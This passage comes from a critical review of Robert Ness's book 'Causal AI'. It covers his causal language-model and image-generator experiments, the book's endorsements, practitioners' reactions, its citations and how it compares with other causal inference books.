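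Each node of the graph has its own language model. Ness fine-tuned GPT-2 on the king vignettes to generate act 1. A second model, based on the text-to-text network BART, generates the prince's act given the king's, and a third generates the kingdom's fate given both. Ness put the models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in August 2023. He connects them in a Pyro program, so a writer can set the prince's act with the do-operator and generate the ending.

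Making the prince act in a certain way can give different endings from searching for stories in which he happened to act that way. Suppose half the kings declare war and half make peace. The prince leads the army in 80 percent of war stories and 20 percent of peace stories. The kingdom falls into poverty in 50 percent of war stories and 10 percent of peace stories, whatever the prince does. Among stories where the prince leads the army, 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent end in poverty. If the writer makes every prince lead the army, the figure is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 percent, because whether the prince leads no longer depends on the king's decision.

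In the talk, Ness compares the two sets of endings by their most distinctive words. This demonstrates the method on small models, and the graph is still an assumption. If some of the vignettes came from writers who preferred tragedy, that preference would influence all three acts, and the do-operator would give the wrong proportions.

### Learning the rules of a video game

Ness has since applied this programme to video. On the podcast, he asked whether a model could learn a game's underlying rules well enough to create new environments that obey them, or to combine the rules of two games. Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues test this experimentally in *Multiverse Mechanica* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They note that developers often infer that a model has learned a game's rules by watching the video it generates. But plausible footage can still break the rules, and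 a few good clips don't establish that the model could have learned the rules from its training data.

The team built a simple fantasy battle game with known rules. Under the shield rule, a warrior may carry a shield with a light weapon but not with a heavy one. A warrior with a shield may block an attack, and a successful block prevents damage. The team writes each part of the rule as a counterfactual statement about a single scene. For the first part, there must be some chance that the warrior would have a shield with a light weapon and, all else equal, would have none with a heavy one.

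To produce data for such statements, the game runs the same scene twice, with the same starting conditions and random seed, but changes one variable in the second run. Anything the change doesn't affect stays identical. Nobody can do this with a patient or a real player, but in a simulated vaccine trial with paired runs, a researcher could count the people the vaccine saved.

The seed acts as the noise in a structural causal model. For the fine-tuning test, the team applied the idea to OpenJourney-v4, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a caption. Two images from a paired run should come from the same starting noise. One term in the training objective therefore penalises any difference between the starting noise recovered by working backwards from each image. A second term penalises differences in the early steps, which determine the overall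 layout.

The training set had 1,000 pairs of still images from the moment an attack lands, with captions generated from the game's variables. An appendix describes these as pairs for the shield rule, while the main text mentions all the game's rules. The team then compared four versions of the model. The likeness scores use SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

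| Training | Difference in recovered noise | Likeness of reconstruction to input | Likeness of counterfactual to the game's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.358 |
| Early-step term only | 0.795 | 0.769 | 0.355 |
| Noise term only | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.129 |
| Both terms | 0.092 | 0.429 | 0.196 |

With both terms, the difference in recovered noise fell by almost 90 percent. But the counterfactual images became less like the ones the game produced, and the model got worse at reconstructing its inputs. Ness and colleagues describe this as a loss of "some pixel-level fidelity".

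That seems generous to the method. The noise term minimises the figures in the first column, so their improvement mainly shows that training worked. Noise is also easier to match across a pair when it retains less information about each image, and that loss of information could explain the poorer reconstructions. The paper's sample images are more encouraging. The shield appears and the rest of the scene mostly stays the same, apart from a small flaw in a sword.

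Image similarity is an imperfect measure of whether a model has learned a rule. Lin and Zhang warn that when little changes in a scene, a system can score well by copying what was already there. A more direct test would count how often the generated warriors carry a shield with a heavy weapon, or take damage after a successful block.

Ness and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It uses still images from a two-dimensional, turn-based game, and an image generator in place of a video world model. The noise term greatly increases the computation needed for training, and no established method measures causal consistency across a whole video. They also describe the testbed as a best case because it supplies explicit pairs that other models would have to learn without.

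## How reviewers and practitioners received it

Nearly two years after its release, the book seems to have no full-length independent review. Most of the public praise comes from endorsements that Ness and Manning chose to print. Some practitioners have discussed its ideas, and at least two research papers cite it.

### Endorsements

Ness's page at Microsoft Research has four long endorsements. Pearl calls the book timely and comprehensive, and praises how Ness leads readers from mathematical principles to applications. Kevin Murphy, a Google researcher and the author of *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, likes the book's mix of theory and working code. Thomas Wiecki, a core developer of the Bayesian modelling library PyMC, praises the book's Bayesian methods and its examples from tech, retail and marketing. Karen Sachs, founder of Next Generation Analytics and Aeon Bio, recommends it as both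 a textbook and a reference, and says its conversational style suits newcomers.

Manning's sales page has shorter versions of Pearl's and Sachs's endorsements and adds one from Sean J. Taylor of OpenAI. Taylor's one-sentence endorsement calls the approaches and code examples "state-of-the-art" and says they "will help readers ramp up quickly". Nearly the same sentence appears under Pearl's name on Ness's page. It isn't clear whether Pearl or Taylor wrote it, so it shouldn't count as two separate opinions.

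Some of the endorsers also have ties to Ness or a stake in his approach. The book builds on Pearl's theory. Sachs wrote a 2016 paper with Ness and the statistician Olga Vitek on learning regulatory relationships from large biomolecular studies. Altdeep's companion page recommends Murphy's textbooks, and Ness promoted Wiecki's PyMC work on the Super Data Science Podcast. None of these people is a disinterested reviewer, though such ties are common in a specialised field and don't make the praise insincere.

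Experts such as Pearl and Wiecki are well qualified to judge whether the book is correct. Both also call it accessible, but it's harder for experts to judge how it reads to a beginner. In his welcome note on Manning's site, Ness says that readers should already be able to script data analyses and should know basic probability, including conditional independence and Bayes' rule, though the book reviews the probability.

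Wiecki's praise for a "thorough treatment" of Bayesian approaches also fits poorly with Ness's remark on the podcast that the book contains "a little bit of Bayesianism". Ness groups Bayesian methods with the statistics, which he tries to keep separate from the causal assumptions. But the companion page names Bayesian decision-making as one of the book's main themes, so Wiecki and Ness may have different standards of thoroughness.

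### Practitioners

Podcast host Jon Krohn called *Causal AI* a "fantastic book" when he interviewed Ness in July 2025, and said its code and examples make a theoretical subject more intuitive. The interview was partly a promotion, since Krohn offered to send copies to five listeners who commented on or reshared his post about the episode.

Most usefully, he asked Ness for a real case in which a causal model had led to a commercial or research result that would otherwise have been out of reach. Ness said the practical examples he could think of from Microsoft were confidential because they involved products, and described the side-quest example instead. That example explains the method well, but the game company is imaginary, and Ness doubts that toy problems persuade practitioners.

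Krohn also read out questions from listeners. The most critical came from Doug McLean, who has a PhD in applied mathematics and is lead data scientist at the British bakery chain Greggs. McLean said he was "really stumped" by causal modelling because "it seems you need to know what to expect first". He was criticising the method in general and didn't mention the book.

Ness replied that data scientists usually think about how to transform the dataset in front of them, for example by taking logarithms, whereas causal inference requires thinking about how the data arose. He accepted that this can be frustrating in industry, where analysts often have little control over data collection. But he said the method is "not asking you to know the answer". It requires assumptions, more for some questions than for others.

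Ness is right about the effect itself. The arrow from quests to purchases in the side-quest graph has no number or sign, so an analyst can draw it without knowing whether side quests raise or lower spending, and then find from the data that they lower it by $10.

McLean is right that the analyst needs to know a good deal about everything else. An analyst who leaves guilds out of the graph gets an estimate of +$14 from the same players. For counterfactuals, the assumptions can be very close to what the analyst is trying to find out. For example, Netflix's assumption that a promotion never puts anyone off is already a claim about the promotion's effect.

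Ness could have added that data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong, which he covers in chapter 4, *Testing the DAG with causal constraints*. Altdeep's page for the chapter lists software that works out which variables should be independent if a graph is correct. But the basic side-quest graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence that the company could check.

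Adding the randomised banner for side quests makes it possible to test the graph. If guild membership is the only common cause of quests and purchases, and the banner affects purchases only through quests, then guild members who do many quests should spend the same on average whether or not they saw the banner. If those who saw it average $58 and the others $63, and the gap is too large to be chance, something in the graph is wrong. Perhaps some players are keen enough to do many quests without a banner, and keen players also spend more. Keenness would then be an unrecorded confounder.

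The company could discover this without expecting it, which is a better answer to McLean than Ness gave. But equal averages wouldn't prove the graph right, because two errors could cancel out.

McLean would still need a graph. Another listener, Adriana Salcedo, a flight attendant training to be a data scientist, asked whether causal AI requires domain knowledge and whether a language model could supply it. Krohn guessed that it mostly does, and said Ness had already answered the second question when he described asking language models for graphs. A graph drafted by a language model could at least give McLean a starting point.

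### Ratings, citations and course use

Reader ratings are too few to be informative. In December 2025, Manning's catalogue page *Causal Inference books* showed a 1 in brackets beside *Causal AI*, apparently its number of ratings.

The code repository looks more popular. By November 2025 it had 708 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like or want to find again. But the repository dates from 2018, and Altdeep describes it as the code for a workshop, so many of those stars may have nothing to do with the book. As of November 2025, it had received no new code since May 2024, months before the finished edition came out, so readers may need to fix examples that newer versions of the libraries have broken.

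In a testimonial on the page for Altdeep's *Causal Modeling in Machine Learning Workshop*, a software developer recalls reading many Bayesian papers without having "a good map of the terrain", and says the class came at the right time. This is some evidence that Ness teaches the subject well in person, but only indirect evidence about the book.

There is little sign so far that university courses have adopted the book. Sachs wrote that she was excited to share it with students, and Manning's page describes Ness as a professor at Northeastern University, but neither shows that a course assigns it.

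*Causal identification with $Y_0$* (Hoyt, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two papers that cite the book. It describes y0, the library that the 2023 tutorial applies to the side-quest example. It says that Ness used y0 to teach identification and the causal hierarchy, and lists his book among the projects that motivated the library's further development. It mistakenly names O'Reilly as the publisher. Its co-author Vitek also wrote the 2016 paper with Ness and Sachs, so this citation isn't fully independent either.

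The paper is more useful for showing a limit to Ness's case for leaving estimation to software. Hoyt and colleagues explain that several Python packages, including DoWhy, implement the simplest general identification algorithm, and that some can also estimate an average effect from the resulting formula. y0 handles a wider range of questions, including counterfactuals and questions that combine data from several studies. But they say that estimating an effect from any formula y0's more advanced algorithms might produce is still an open research problem. An analyst can therefore use y0 to find out that a question has an answer but have no standard tool for calculating it.

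The other citation is in the reference list of *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, by Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026). They study how to assign responsibility for a particular outcome, which is close to what the probability of necessity measures. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank rejects her.

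The obvious test is to change one fact at a time. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her for that instead. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her for being a woman. The probability of necessity is therefore zero for both her gender and her credit, even though the bank never looked at her credit.

Urbaniak and colleagues solve this by holding some facts about the case fixed. Alice didn't fail a credit check, because she never had one. If she had been a man and still hadn't failed a check, the bank would have given her the loan, so her gender caused the rejection. No similar choice of fixed facts makes her credit the cause.

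Searching every combination of facts to hold fixed quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. In their benchmark, an exact search exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Their method samples combinations instead, and it identified the right cause 85 percent of the time with 89 variables. They also applied it to a deployed property valuation model trained on millions of data points.

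The paper supports Ness's choice of tools, though it doesn't evaluate his book. The team wrote its models in ChiRho, an extension of Pyro that Ness recommends on the companion page for chapter 9. The method works with causal models that contain neural networks, but the team acknowledges that a more flexible network doesn't solve the identification problem.

### How it compares with other books

In his endorsement, Murphy writes that there are many theoretical books on causality and a few practical ones, and that Ness's combines "the best of both worlds". The companion page lists three alternatives to Ness's "opinionated" approach: Scott Cunningham's *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, Aleksander Molak's *Causal Inference and Discovery in Python*, and *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer*, which Pearl co-wrote.

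Of the three books, Molak's *Causal Inference and Discovery in Python* (2023) is the closest to Ness's. According to the contents list in O'Reilly's library listing, it also combines theory with Python code, and it covers Pearl's hierarchy, the do-calculus, the front-door formula and DoWhy's four steps. Ness's mix of theory and practice is therefore less unusual than Murphy suggests.

The two books differ more in which topics they cover at length. Molak's has two chapters on estimation methods, including matching, doubly robust methods and causal forests. Ness prefers to leave much of this to software libraries, and complained on the podcast that with a lot of causal inference books "it feels like you're having to get a whole new master's degree". Molak's book also has three chapters on where causal graphs come from and how algorithms can infer them from data. These chapters address McLean's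 difficulty more directly than anything in Ness's chapter list.

Ness covers counterfactuals in more depth than Molak, who introduces them in a chapter on Pearl's hierarchy. Ness has one chapter on the concepts, another on the algorithm and a third on when counterfactual questions have answers. He said on the podcast that he covers the hierarchy "probably more so than any other book". He also has chapters on reinforcement learning and language models, which Molak treats more briefly. Molak's intended readers, who include machine learning engineers, researchers and technically minded entrepreneurs, need only basic Python, probability and statistics.

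Aleix Ruiz de Villa's *Causal Inference for Data Science* (Manning, 2024) is shorter, at 392 pages, and addresses everyday business problems such as pricing and advertising. It also uses causal graphs, but the publisher says readers won't need advanced statistics or high-level mathematics. It covers when to run an experiment and how to tell whether the recorded variables are enough for an analysis.

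An analyst who has guild records and only wants the average effect of side quests could probably start with Ruiz de Villa. Molak is a better choice for someone who has a hundred columns of player data and no clear idea which variables affect which. Ness's book is most useful for questions about what a particular player would have spent, or for models whose variables are images or text.
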